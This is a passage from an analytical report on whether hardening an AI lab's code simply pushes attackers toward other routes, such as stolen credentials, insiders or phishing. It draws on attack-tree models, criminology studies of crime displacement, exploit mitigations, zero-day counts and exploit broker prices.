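Shared steps can also lead analysts to miscalculate the cost of an attack. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues give an abstract example that fits the stolen credential well. An attacker must pass two layers of defense. An exploit costing 3 defeats the first, a different exploit costing 4 defeats the second, and one credential costing 2 defeats either. An analyst who adds the cheapest option at each layer gets 4, but the true cost is 2 because the attacker has to steal the credential only once. Removing both software flaws would leave the cost at 2, while making the credential useless would raise it to 7. Such overlaps are hard to handle in large attack trees. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg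 and colleagues prove that finding the smallest successful attack is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case.

Reliability engineers met this problem much earlier. If two versions of a program each fail once in 1,000 uses and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million uses. Littlewood and Strigini (2004) write in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* that claims of such independence are "rarely (if ever) correct". In experiments, separately written versions tended to fail on the same inputs. Using several versions still helped a lot on average, but less than independence would predict.

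Littlewood and Strigini carry the mathematics over to security, using systems that detect intrusions. For two layers A and B,

chance that both miss an attack = Q(A) × Q(B) + covariance

where Q is the average share of attacks that a layer misses. The covariance is positive if the layers tend to miss the same attacks, zero if their failures are unrelated, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses.

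Suppose half of all attacks use malicious software and half use stolen passwords. A lab's first layer misses 10% of the malicious software and 50% of the stolen passwords, which is 30% on average. The lab can add one of three second layers, each of which also misses 30% on average.

| Second layer | Misses malicious software | Misses stolen passwords | Both layers miss, with an even mix of attacks | Both layers miss, if attackers pick the better method |
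|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weakness as the first | 10% | 50% | 13% | 25% |
| No particular weakness | 30% | 30% | 9% | 15% |
| Opposite weakness | 50% | 10% | 5% | 5% |

The three would get the same average score if each were tested alone, so a lab that chose by that score could buy the worst of them. In the last column, I extend Littlewood and Strigini's equation to displacement. They note only that attackers control the mix of attacks.

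Switching to stolen passwords nearly doubles attackers' success when both layers share a weakness, but gains them nothing when the layers have opposite weaknesses.

Littlewood and Strigini call this kind of choice "tailored diversity". In defense in depth, each layer should be especially strong against the threats most likely to get past the others. For a lab that has just audited its code, that means controls on stolen credentials and wrong settings. The idea also applies within the audit. They report experiments in which different methods of finding faults did better together than would be expected if their results were statistically independent, which is a reason to keep using fuzzing alongside an AI model.

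Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, simulated attacks on whole networks, including some that begin by deceiving a user. Assuming that different programs have independent flaws made the attacker's job look harder than it was. Running a variety of programs didn't always help, because some of the alternatives were badly made. The two most effective strategies were strict access control on each machine, which blocks any action that nobody has explicitly authorized, and reducing either software flaws or attackers' access to exploits. These results depend on the values the researchers chose for the simulation, but they suggest that hardening code helps even when people remain easy to fool.

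### Chances to notice an intruder

Each extra step also gives the defender another chance to detect an intruder. If a lab has a 20% chance of catching an intruder at each step, the intruder has a 51% chance of getting through three steps undetected and a 21% chance of getting through seven.

Seven is the number of phases in the kill chain of Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, who worked on network defense at the arms maker Lockheed Martin:

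1. Reconnaissance: the attacker researches the target.
2. Weaponization: the attacker packs an exploit together with a program for remote access.
3. Delivery: the package reaches the target, for example by email.
4. Exploitation: the attacker's code runs, usually through a software flaw, though the attacker may exploit the user instead.
5. Installation: the remote-access program settles in.
6. Command and control: the program contacts the attacker for orders.
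7. Actions on objectives: the attacker copies data or moves on to other machines.

Hutchins and colleagues list patching only at the exploitation phase in their chart of defenses. Filters can stop delivery, antivirus software can stop installation, and a firewall can block contact with the attacker. They argue that "just one mitigation" is enough to break the chain. MITRE (2012), a nonprofit research organization, holds that defenders who understand the whole chain have more chances to detect and respond to an attack.

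Their evidence is a series of three attempts on Lockheed Martin in March 2009. The first two emails carried PDF files that exploited a known flaw in Adobe's software, for which no patch was yet available. Two and a half weeks later, the attackers sent a PowerPoint file that exploited a zero-day flaw, which Microsoft did not patch until May. This attempt failed despite the new exploit because the attackers sent the email through the same internet address as the second one and included the same remote-access program as in both earlier attempts, and the defenders were already watching for these.

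An attacker who deceives an employee instead of using an exploit, but keeps the same tools and servers, could fail in the same way. To get past such a defense, attackers have to change most of their operation at once, which takes far more work than changing one step. Still, this is a company's account of its own success against one campaign, and it can't include intrusions the company never noticed.

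The argument is weaker when the intruder has valid credentials. An intruder who logs in with a real password needs no exploit and may not need to install anything, and so skips several of the seven phases. The remaining activity can look like an employee's normal work. In Hutchins and colleagues' chart, the only way to detect the final phase is the audit log, a record of who did what, and somebody has to recognize the theft in it.

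This can eliminate the gain from an audit. In the three-step theft, suppose the lab catches half of the intruders who use the software flaw but only one in ten of those who use the misconfiguration. Before the audit, the flaw gives an intruder a 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 chance of getting past the middle step unseen, and the misconfiguration gives a 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 chance. An intruder who takes detection into account would already be using the misconfiguration, so the audit changes nothing. If the lab also learned to catch half of the intruders who use the misconfiguration, their chance would fall to 0.15, and the audit would again cut an intruder's chance of success by 40%.

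### When the two views disagree

Let *C* be the attacker's best chance of success on any complete path that needs a flaw in the audited code, and *N* the best chance on any path that needs none. The attacker takes the better of the two. An audit lowers *C* to a smaller value *C*′, so the defender gains

max(*C*, *N*) − max(*C*′, *N*)

In the three-step theft, *C* is 0.06, *C*′ is 0.012 and *N*, for the path through the misconfiguration, is 0.036, so the gain is 0.024. If *N* is at least as large as *C*, the gain is zero.

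Someone who holds the weakest-link view can accept all of this, as long as "route" means a complete path. The quarrel is over what belongs in *N*. A pessimist observes that a phone call fools an employee 30% of the time, enters 0.3 for *N*, and concludes that the audit is pointless. A believer in defense in depth replies that the caller still needs a software flaw to get any further, so the call belongs in *C*. They reach different verdicts on the audit when three conditions hold together:

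- Attackers can take a first step without a software flaw, and that step succeeds more often than a whole attack through code.
- The first step does not reach the target by itself.
- *C* is larger than *N*, after counting wrong settings, shared credentials and the chance of detection.

If the first condition fails, code is the easiest way in and both sides recommend the audit. If either of the others fails, the audit doesn't help against this attacker, and defense in depth gives no reason to expect that it would. Schneier's example is PGP, a program that encrypts email. Lengthening its key from 1,024 to 2,048 bits did nothing against an attacker who could record the victim's keystrokes. He compares relying on the longer key to planting one enormous stake and hoping the enemy runs into it.

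A lab can check the second condition without estimating probabilities, by listing the accounts whose holders could copy the weights with no further step.

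## Field studies of displacement in crime and terrorism

The models assume that an attacker compares routes and switches when one becomes too difficult. Criminologists have studied for decades how far real offenders behave this way, mostly by looking at burglars, car thieves and street dealers. The question began as an objection to crime prevention, that a lock or a patrol may not be worth paying for if it only sends the thief next door.

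### How to measure crime that moves

Field studies of displacement usually compare three areas before and after a new defense is introduced. The treated area gets the defense. The buffer area next to it doesn't, and displaced crime would most likely turn up there. The control area is similar to the treated area but far enough away to be unaffected, so it shows roughly what would have happened without the defense.

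The standard summary figure is the weighted displacement quotient, which Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson introduced in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention* (2003). In Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for police analysts, it looks like this:

WDQ = (Dₐ/Cₐ − D_b/C_b) ÷ (Rₐ/Cₐ − R_b/C_b)

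*R* is the number of crimes in the treated area, *D* the number in the buffer and *C* the number in the control area, and *b* and *a* mean before and after. If the defense worked, a positive result suggests diffusion of benefits and a negative one suggests displacement, which cancels the whole gain at −1.

Suppose new locks go into a neighborhood with these results:

| Area | Crimes before | Crimes after | Expected after, from the control area's trend |
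|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 100 | 60 | 80 |
| Buffer | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Control | 200 | 160 | 160 |

Crime fell by 20% in the control area, where nobody changed the locks. After allowing for that fall, the locks prevented 20 crimes, but 10 of those reappeared in the buffer. The quotient is −0.5, and the net reduction is 10 crimes. Without the control area, the locks would appear to have prevented 40 crimes and moved none.

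Bowers and Johnson attribute displacement to a defense only if crime fell in the treated area. The same condition applies to computer intrusions. If break-ins through code have not fallen, a rise in fraudulent phone calls can't be displacement from code.

In a neighborhood scheme in Lancashire, England, crimes fell from 207 to 110 in the treated area and from 178 to 157 in the buffer, while they rose from 308 to 318 in the control area. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Illustration of the Use of the GE, NE, WDQ, and TNE* reports a weighted displacement quotient of 0.411 for these counts, but they give 0.26. Either figure indicates diffusion. The scheme prevented an estimated total of about 131 crimes, including about 27 in the buffer.

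These methods can miss displacement that spreads out. Andresen (2010), in *Displacement*, imagines nine neighborhoods in a square. The middle one has ten crimes per period and the other eight have five each. A prevention scheme halves crime in the middle, and the other five crimes move to five different neighbors. All the prevented crime has been displaced, but a rise from five to six in any one neighborhood looks like ordinary variation. Even the total for all eight rises only from 40 to 45, which could easily be chance. Andresen concludes that studies probably understate displacement. The problem would be worse for computer intrusions, where a displaced attacker can choose among thousands of organizations, many of which never notice a break-in.

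### What the reviews found

Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers published the best-known review in 2009. It covers situational prevention, which changes the setting of a crime, for example with locks or lighting, rather than the offender's character. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1*, they started from more than 200 evaluations and found 102 that allowed a check for displacement or diffusion. Those contained 574 checks, and two reviewers judged each one independently. Signs of displacement appeared in 26% of the checks and signs of diffusion in 27%. In the 13 studies that let them compare the sizes of the effects, displacement in space was on average smaller than the gain from prevention.

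The breakdown by kind of displacement in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* is less comforting than these two percentages, which people often quote as if they applied equally to every kind.

| What might change | Checks | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offense | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
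| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Diffusion was more common than displacement only for place. In the other four rows combined, displacement appeared in 28% of the checks and diffusion in 17%. The reassuring average therefore depends heavily on studies of whether crime moved nearby, which matters least on the internet. Only 49 checks looked at changes of method, the closest match to an intruder who gives up on code and phones the help desk, and few of the underlying evaluations had a design that could measure such changes reliably.

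Later reviews have pooled effect sizes instead of counting results. In 2011, Bowers and colleagues pooled 16 evaluations of policing focused on particular places and found that diffusion of benefits was at least as likely as displacement. A year later, Braga and colleagues pooled 13 evaluations of policing at crime hot spots and found a small but statistically significant diffusion of benefits. Some of the same studies appear in several reviews, so the reviews' agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

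A newer review from CREST, a British research center on security threats, covers studies published up to March 2021. Of 69 studies that tried to measure displacement, 38 (55%) found some. Of 33 that tried to measure diffusion, 30 (91%) found it. The displacement figure is not directly comparable with the one Guerette and Bowers reported in 2009, which was about half as large, because CREST counts whole studies and they counted checks. A study that looked for five kinds of displacement and found one would count as one out of one in CREST's tally and one out of five in theirs. The 91% may overstate how common diffusion is, because fewer than half as many studies looked for it and researchers may be more likely to report on diffusion when they have found some. CREST also warns that many of the studies have designs too weak to establish what caused the changes.

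### Jersey City

Most evaluations treat displacement as an afterthought. In *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study*, Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues (2010) describe what they believe was the first study designed mainly to find it. They chose two small areas of Jersey City, New Jersey, one with a street prostitution market and the other with a drug market and violent crime. They expected people who depended on these trades for money to keep working under pressure, which should have made displacement easy to see.

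Police then concentrated on the two areas. In the drug area, a nine-officer task force worked where two officers had been assigned before. The researchers marked out two buffer zones around each area, one adjacent and one farther out. Police gave the buffer zones no extra attention. Trained observers watched street blocks for 20 minutes at a time, more than 6,000 times in all, and counted what they saw.

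In the first month, observed prostitution fell by almost 70% in its target area, and observed drug activity fell by 55% in the other target area. Neither moved into the buffers. Prostitution in the buffers fell by 38% to 64% after adjustment for citywide trends, and most of those declines were statistically significant. Drug activity in the buffers also fell, but it started so low that the declines were not significant at the 5% level.

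The study was not a randomized experiment and had no comparison sites. The researchers used emergency calls from the whole city to adjust for general trends. They also planned a third site, for burglary, but dropped it because the police carried out the program there inconsistently. Burglary would have been the closest match to breaking into a computer.

The reasons for this result are clearer from the interviews than from the counts. Only three people arrested in the prostitution area and six in the drug area said they had moved their work elsewhere. Most offenders lived nearby and knew the area. A dealer who moved risked a violent dispute with whoever already sold in the new area. "You can't deal in areas you aren't living in," one dealer said. Some offenders changed their methods instead, for example by arranging to meet clients in advance to stay off the street.

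Crime fell in the buffer areas partly for two reasons that have little to do with hardening targets. Police had arrested some of the people who committed crimes in both the crackdown area and the buffers, whereas a code audit doesn't lead to arrests. Offenders also didn't know where the crackdown ended, so they stayed away from streets that the police were ignoring.

### When one way in closes

A few studies look directly at changes of method. Bowers, Johnson and Hirschfield (2004) evaluated gates that closed off the alleys behind rows of houses, so that burglars could no longer easily reach the back doors. After a delay, burglars began to use front doors and other ways in more often, but burglary in the area still fell substantially. The front doors were as weak as before, but many burglars evidently preferred the back for reasons such as being out of sight, and some were unwilling to use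 another way in.

The case in CREST's review that most resembles the forecast for AI labs comes from the port of Rotterdam. After the port tightened its physical security, employees of port companies or government agencies became involved in cocaine trafficking by bypassing security checks or supplying traffickers with information and access cards. Criminologists call this perpetrator displacement, because a new kind of offender steps in. The case supports the claim that displacement happens, but it is a single study, and CREST does not say whether less cocaine got through afterwards.

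Blocking one type of crime doesn't always lead to a visible rise in others. In Sweden, new identification procedures greatly reduced check fraud, and researchers found no sign that offenders had switched to a range of other crimes, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. The case is relevant here because check fraud doesn't tie offenders to a particular place. But the researchers may have missed some displacement, since the Center also warns that offenders may move to crimes that are hard to detect.

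### Protection that thieves can see

LoJack is a radio transmitter hidden in a car that lets police find the car if it is stolen. Nothing on the outside of the car reveals it. In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998), Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt studied its introduction in American cities. They started from the idea that protection a criminal can see, such as barbed wire, may shift crime to people without it, while hidden protection may help those people.

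Car theft fell sharply in central cities where LoJack was available, and by less in the rest of the state. Theft rates fell by 50% in Boston after its introduction, by 35% in Newark and by almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach, according to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*. Those raw declines include the effects of any other changes in crime in the cities at the time. Only a small share of owners had bought the device, and their cars were no less likely to be stolen than their neighbors' cars, so everyone who parked nearby benefited.

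Repeat offending helps to explain how so few devices could have such a large effect. If 5% of cars carry one, a thief who steals 20 cars has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of taking at least one that leads the police to him, while a thief who steals only one car has a 5% chance. Hidden protection therefore deters people who steal for a living far more than someone who plans a single theft, and an attack on one lab's model weights may be closer to a single theft.

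In Mexico, thieves could tell which cars had LoJack because Ford installed it in certain new models in only some states, and the list of models was public. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, found that the risk of theft fell by 48% for the equipped cars, but 18% of the prevented thefts reappeared as thefts of the same models in states where they had no LoJack. For every 100 thefts expected without the device, it prevented 48, but about 9 of those took place elsewhere. This left a net reduction of about 39 thefts, although owners of the unprotected cars were worse off. An earlier version, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, contrasts this with the American case and notes that LoJack harms other owners when thieves can distinguish the protected cars.

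Engine immobilizers, which stop a car from starting without the right electronic key, are another case of partial protection. The European Union made them compulsory in new cars from 1998, so a thief could guess from a car's age whether it had one. Jan van Ours and Ben Vollaard, in *The Engine Immobiliser* (2016), estimate that the rule greatly reduced car theft in the Netherlands, even after counting thefts that shifted to older cars. Immobilizers are a better comparison for code audits than LoJack because they make the theft itself harder, while LoJack raises the thief's chance of getting caught.

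Visible protection can help or hurt a lab. An attacker can often find out which software a lab runs and whether it is up to date, and companies often announce their audits. Hardened code is therefore visible protection, like that of the Mexican Fords, and an attacker who sees it can look for a softer target. The lab benefits if that target is another company, but if it is the lab's own help desk, the lab has only saved the attacker the time of trying the code first. Hidden alarms on accounts and internal systems are more like the American LoJack, since an intruder who doesn't know where they are has to worry about every route.

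### Hijackers and metal detectors

The best-known evidence that attackers do switch comes from terrorism. American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors in January 1973. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), Walter Enders and Todd Sandler studied quarterly counts of transnational attacks from 1968 to 1988. They used a vector autoregression, a statistical model in which the number of attacks of each kind depends on the recent numbers of every kind. This let them estimate, for example, how a policy aimed at hijackings later affected the number of kidnappings.

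They estimate that in the long run the detectors reduced hijackings but increased assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking. Stronger defenses at American embassies similarly reduced attacks on the buildings but increased assassinations. In both cases the defense made one method harder without changing the attackers' motive, and some of the violence shifted to other methods.

This is stronger evidence for displacement than anything from Jersey City, because the attackers were organized, had political aims and could plan across borders. But world terrorism has no control area, a problem the neighborhood studies try to avoid, so any other change around 1973 can distort the estimate. In February of that year, for instance, the United States and Cuba agreed to prosecute or return hijackers, which gave some of them a separate reason to stop.

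The results also do not show that metal detectors were futile, because a count of incidents treats the hijacking of a plane with 150 passengers and the murder of one official as equal. Judging the gain requires weighing how much harm each attack does and who suffers it. Airline passengers became safer even if diplomats did not. When an intruder switches from a lab's code to its staff, the lab is the victim in both cases, so it does not benefit in the way passengers did.

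### From burglars to a state service

Andresen lists four assumptions behind the belief that crime always moves: offenders need to commit a certain amount of crime, are willing to change how or where they commit it, weigh drawbacks against rewards, and have alternatives. The first two often don't hold for ordinary offenders. When Bennett and Wright interviewed burglars for a 1984 study, only 43% said they would look for another opportunity if something stopped them. Some took the setback as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day.

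A state service with orders to obtain a lab's weights fits all four much better. It won't give up because one method is blocked, and it may already employ hackers, agents who recruit insiders, and people who tamper with equipment. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing expects displacement to be more likely when offenders are highly motivated, know other methods and have other opportunities close by. On that basis, the 22% of checks that found a change of method is probably much too low a forecast for such a service.

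Many of the literature's reasons for optimism also depend on place. *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022), a briefing from the European Union's crime prevention network (EUCPN), argues that the end of offending and the diffusion of benefits frequently outweigh displacement, partly because much crime is linked to hot spots, such as an industrial area that empties after closing time. An intruder in another country isn't tied to a lab's neighborhood in this way. Intruders also have no obvious equivalent of the turf that kept Jersey City's dealers in place, since two intelligence services can break into the same company without meeting.

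Diffusion is less likely with an intelligence service than with ordinary offenders. In *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, Clarke and Weisburd attribute it to offenders being unsure how far the added risk extends and underestimating the rewards that remain. A service that spends months studying a lab will misjudge both less often. It may still not know which accounts have alarms, and the lab can preserve that part of the uncertainty.

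The need to learn new skills is a stronger reason to hope that displacement will be limited, at least against some attackers. Even a motivated criminal needs time to learn a new method, and commits fewer crimes in the meantime. A large intelligence service with a separate team for each method loses less time, but to recruit an insider its officers still have to find a suitable employee and win that person's trust.

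As in the cost models, even a state should give up once every remaining route costs more than the target is worth to it. But that limit may be enormous, and a lab can't infer from studies of burglars that its attackers are near it. The Rotterdam port and the metal detectors are better guides for a lab's planning than Jersey City, because organized offenders in both cases found another way. Researchers did not establish how much the defender gained in either case, and CREST says that shifts in target, method and perpetrator remain poorly studied for terrorism, where they may matter most.

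## What happened after exploit mitigations and memory-safe languages

Microsoft, Google and others spent years adding exploit mitigations to operating systems and browsers, and more recently they began writing new code in memory-safe languages. People who expect attackers to move to other targets as AI hardens code often cite this effort as a precedent. Attackers have had plenty of time to respond to it, and Microsoft and Google have both counted the flaws that attackers used.

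### How attackers answered each mitigation

Most of these protections deal with memory errors. A program written in C or C++ may write past the end of the space it set aside for some data, or keep using memory after releasing it. An attacker who can trigger such an error may be able to change values that control what the program does next.

*Windows 10 Mitigation Improvements* (Weston, 2016) uses a 2003 flaw in Internet Explorer to show how simple exploiting a memory flaw once was. The attacker sent the browser more data than it had room for. The excess overwrote the address where the browser would resume work after its current task, so the browser jumped to the attacker's instructions instead. Software makers then blocked the parts of such attacks one by one.

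| Mitigation | What it stops | How attackers responded |
|---|---|---|
| Non-executable memory | Running incoming data as instructions | They strung together scraps of the program's own instructions |
| Address randomization | Knowing in advance where those scraps are | They used a memory error to read the program's memory and find them |
| Control-flow integrity | Jumping to places that the program never normally jumps to | They overwrote addresses that the checks didn't cover, or called permitted functions at the wrong moment |
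| Sandboxing | Reaching the rest of the machine from a hijacked program | They added another flaw, often in the operating system |

Weston lists four steps for the 2003 exploit and eight for a kind common by 2016. In the later kind, the attacker first corrupts the recorded length of a list, so that the browser reads and writes far beyond the list's end. Reading there reveals where the browser's code is in memory. The attacker then chains together short pieces of that code, usually to make a stretch of data executable again. By then the attacker has got about as far as the 2003 exploit did, but is still inside a sandbox.

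Control-flow integrity had known gaps from the start. Microsoft's version, Control Flow Guard, checked jumps against a list of valid destinations but left return addresses unprotected. Microsoft planned to protect those with a new feature in Intel's processors. In 2018, it removed Control Flow Guard from the program that pays researchers for ways around its mitigations (Microsoft, 2018). A year later, Ben Hawkes, who led a team at Google that looked for security flaws, thought that browser mitigations had stalled and that exploit developers were ahead for the time being, according to PortSwigger's *Exploit mitigation can only go so far*.

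All four responses kept attackers in code. In an attack tree, the mitigations would turn one step into several joined by AND.

### Microsoft's counts

Weston argued for mitigations partly on economic grounds. An exploit's market price was about ten times that of the flaw it used, so a company that only hunted for flaws was targeting the attacker's cheapest asset.

His figures cover flaws in Microsoft products that let an attacker run code or gain higher privileges. Of the 218 that Microsoft patched in 2010, attackers exploited 61 within 30 days of the patch. Of the 414 it patched in 2015, they exploited 18. The exploited share fell from 28% to 4%, but this exaggerates the improvement because Microsoft was fixing nearly twice as many flaws. The number of exploited flaws still fell by 70%.

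The number of Internet Explorer zero-days that let attackers run code fell from eight in 2013 to four in 2014 and one in 2015. All four in 2014 came before Microsoft added its first hardening against reused memory that June. The timing fits Weston's account, but the numbers are small. Microsoft also introduced other defenses over the following year, such as blocking outdated versions of Java, and his data can't separate their effects from those of the memory hardening.

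In February 2019, Microsoft security engineer Matt Miller told a conference in Israel that exploitation had kept falling from its 2010 peak while the number of patched flaws grew, and that self-spreading internet worms were no longer a regular event. About 70% of the flaws Microsoft patched were still memory errors. PortSwigger reports that criminals had come to rely more on phishing, fake technical support and malicious documents. Miller (2020) repeated the point in later slides: "Many attackers have pivoted to alternative tactics with better ROI" (return on investment).

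This is probably the most direct statement of displacement by someone with access to good data, but the data show only that exploitation fell where Microsoft added defenses, which the field studies of crime treat as a precondition for displacement. Miller's slides don't include counts of phishing before and after. Deception was also common well before 2019. In Microsoft's data for 2011, 44.8% of malware spread through some action by the user and zero-days accounted for less than 1% of attacks, according to eWeek's *Zero-Days Account for Less Than 1 Percent of Attacks*. Miller includes ransomware among the alternative tactics, but it pays well, so criminals had reason to adopt it whether or not Windows became harder to exploit.

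Some attackers may have changed their timing instead. An older Microsoft report counted only one flaw in 2013 that attackers first exploited more than 30 days after the patch, 91% fewer than in 2010. The report suggests that attackers were hurrying to use flaws before anyone disclosed them. But zero-days also fell, from about 18 in 2011 to 13 in 2013, so attackers didn't make up for the drop in late exploits by using more zero-days.

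The attackers who kept exploiting code matter most for an AI lab. In 2018, 90% of the zero-days in Microsoft products turned up in targeted attacks, the kind that state espionage groups carry out, according to MacSurfer's *Microsoft: Improved security features are delaying hackers*. The rest came from people trying out published test code, not from criminals after money. The mitigations seem to have made exploits too expensive for ordinary criminals, while the most capable attackers kept paying for them. This is nearly the opposite of the forecast that capable attackers will be the ones to stop exploiting code. Those attackers may also have used more phishing, but a count of zero-days wouldn't show it.

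Miller also found that only 38% of the zero-days from 2015 to 2019 worked against the newest version of Windows, according to TechRadar's *Zero-day defenses are a good reason why you need the latest version*. An up-to-date machine would not necessarily have stopped the attacks that used the other 62%, because attackers choose a tool that is good enough for the target in front of them. Against a better-protected target, they would have used a different tool if they had one. Mark Dowd, a veteran of the exploit trade, raised this objection to similar claims about Apple's Lockdown Mode, according to Ellis (2026) in *What Is a Bug Worth?*.

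### Fewer memory errors in Android

As Google adopted memory-safe languages in Android, its phone operating system, it tracked how the system's vulnerabilities changed. Memory errors fell from 76% of vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024 (The Tech Tribune, *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%*), and their number fell from 223 to fewer than 50 over the same period (The Hacker News, 2025). In 2025 their share dropped below 20% for the first time (Vander Stoep, 2025, *Rust in Android*).

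Google achieved this by writing more of its new code in Rust and other memory-safe languages. It kept the old code rather than rewriting it, and the flaws there dwindled as people found and fixed them.

Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory-safety flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 in its C and C++ code. The Rust estimate is based on one flaw in roughly 5 million lines, and Rust code is younger, so people have had less time to find its flaws. But even if the Rust code had ten times as many flaws as Google has found, the C and C++ code would still have about 500 times as many per million lines.

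Google caught that one flaw, in a library that reads image files, before any public release. It would have been useless to an attacker anyway, because Android's memory allocator puts guard pages around some blocks of memory, and an overflow that hits one crashes the program. Google therefore keeps its mitigations even where it uses Rust.

Android's flaws other than memory errors may have increased from about 70 in 2019 to as many as 158 in 2024, if the percentages and the counts describe the same set. The total still fell, from about 293 to at most about 208. The increase in other flaws could come from a growing code base, or from researchers who turned to them once memory errors became scarce. These are flaws that people reported to Google, and most have nothing to do with an attack, so the evidence for what attackers did has to come from the flaws they exploited.

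### Where attackers found zero-days in 2025

*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. The yearly total has stayed between 60 and 100 in recent years. The counts change slightly as new evidence comes in. An earlier edition, *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024), listed 97 for 2023 and a record 106 for 2021.

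Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the 2025 zero-days, far below their share in 2021 and 2022. Operating systems accounted for 39 (44%), up from 31 the year before. Another 43 (48%), up from 36, were in enterprise products, the software and appliances that organizations run. Both figures for enterprise products were the highest Google has recorded.

Charrier and colleagues take the browser figure as a sign that hardening works. They also warn that attackers have become better at hiding, which may account for part of the drop, though nobody knows how much.

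Attackers who still went after browsers turned to other code in the same exploit chain. Charrier and colleagues examined several sandbox escapes from 2025, and all of them went through the operating system or device-specific components rather than the browser sandbox's own generic code. One chain against Android phones combined flaws in the part of Chrome that displays web pages, Qualcomm's graphics library and a graphics driver. The graphics flaws were in the software that runs the graphics chip, although Google calls some of these components hardware. This report therefore counts them as attacks on code, which an audit could find, rather than as tampering with equipment.

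Less protected software offered an easier way in. In late 2024 and early 2025, someone uploaded malicious image files to a public malware database, and Google traced them to an attack on Samsung phones. The files exploited a memory error in a Samsung image library written in C++. Samsung had built the library without control-flow protections, and the library ran unsandboxed in a service that could read every photo on the phone. One flaw was therefore enough to reach the photos, even though Android's own code had been getting safer for years. Google hasn't confirmed that attackers used this flaw before the patch, but two of the year's confirmed zero-days worked under the same conditions.

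Many enterprise products are even easier to attack. Of the 43 enterprise zero-days, 21 were in security and networking products such as firewalls and remote-access gateways. Attackers often got in through command injection, in which a product treats text from a stranger as a command. This requires none of the eight steps on Weston's list. Most of these devices also can't run the monitoring software that companies put on laptops and servers, so intruders are harder to notice, and Google thinks its count of 14 zero-days in devices at the network's edge is too low.

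### How much of this is displacement?

A steady total with a changing mix doesn't show complete displacement, in which attackers move every lost browser attack to a firewall. One reason is that hardening inflates the count. Suppose attackers once ran ten operations a year with one flaw each, and now run five that need three flaws each. Operations have halved, but zero-days have risen from 10 to 15. The mobile count was 17 in 2023, 9 in 2024 and 15 in 2025, and Charrier and colleagues say that chains of three or more flaws pushed up the 2025 figure.

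The attackers also differ. Companies that sell spyware to governments concentrate on phones and browsers. In 2025, for the first time, Google attributed more zero-days to these companies than to traditional state espionage groups, which used just over half of theirs on security appliances and edge devices. A spyware customer can't read a journalist's messages through a company's firewall, so the growth in firewall attacks need not come from anyone who used to attack browsers. Showing displacement would require following the same group over time, which yearly totals don't do.

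The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) does describe the same attackers changing course. Kowatek's *Securing Perimeter Products Must Be a Priority, Says NCSC* quotes its account, in which early intruders exploited simple flaws and weak passwords at the edge of the network. When organizations secured the edge, many attackers "stopped bothering with the perimeter" and turned to phishing and users' own software. Makers of that software then improved its defenses. In Trend Micro's summary of the rest, attackers returned to firewalls and remote-access products because these had become easier to breach than popular programs on users' machines.

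In this account, attackers moved from software to phishing and later came back. This matches the models in which an attacker takes the easiest route, and it means that displacement can reverse. But the account is based on one agency's experience, and neither summary includes the number of attackers who moved.

Google's data can't show whether attackers left software, because it doesn't count intruders who bribe an employee or buy a stolen password instead of using a zero-day. If half of all espionage had switched to bribery in 2025, the list of 90 zero-days could look the same. There is fairly good evidence that attackers moved to other links in a chain and to less hardened products. The evidence that they left software consists of Miller's remark and the NCSC's recollection, so the case for that has to rest on breach records that cover every route.

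### What brokers pay for an exploit

Broker prices give a rough indication of whether exploits became more expensive. Brokers buy working exploits from developers and resell them, mostly to governments. In January 2019, the broker Zerodium raised its top offer for an exploit that takes over an iPhone without any action by the user from $1.5 million to $2 million, and doubled its offer for exploits against WhatsApp and iMessage to $1 million. *Prices for Zero-Day Exploits Are Rising* (Schneier, 2019) quotes a report that attributes the increases to growing demand and harder targets.

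A competitor, Crowdfense, offered at most $3 million in 2019, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Exploit broker offers millions of dollars for iOS, Android zero-day exploits*. By 2024 it offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone exploits, 9to5Mac reported. Its new program went up to $9 million and, as Security Affairs noted, also covered enterprise software. Adding enterprise software fits the shift in Google's counts, although Crowdfense may just have wanted a wider range of exploits to sell.

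But advertised prices can be far higher than sale prices. In one example Ellis gives, the advertised maximum was $20 million, while the exploits sold for about $162,000 each. Brokers pay in installments over several months, so the seller may not receive the full amount if the maker patches the flaw. The buyer also has to keep the exploit working after every update, and the advertised price doesn't include that expense. In another of Ellis's examples, maintaining a $7 million exploit costs $200,000 a month, or $4.8 million over two years.

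Demand also affects prices. 9to5Mac's *iOS and Android security is driving up the price for zero-day WhatsApp* attributes the rise to both better phone security and the war in Ukraine. Prices at the top of the market are also weak evidence about ordinary criminals. EngineerIT's *Half of dark web exploit listings target zero-day vulnerabilities* reports that Kaspersky, a security company, found an average price of about $100,000 for exploits that run code remotely in underground listings from 2023 and 2024. The article adds that many such listings may be scams.

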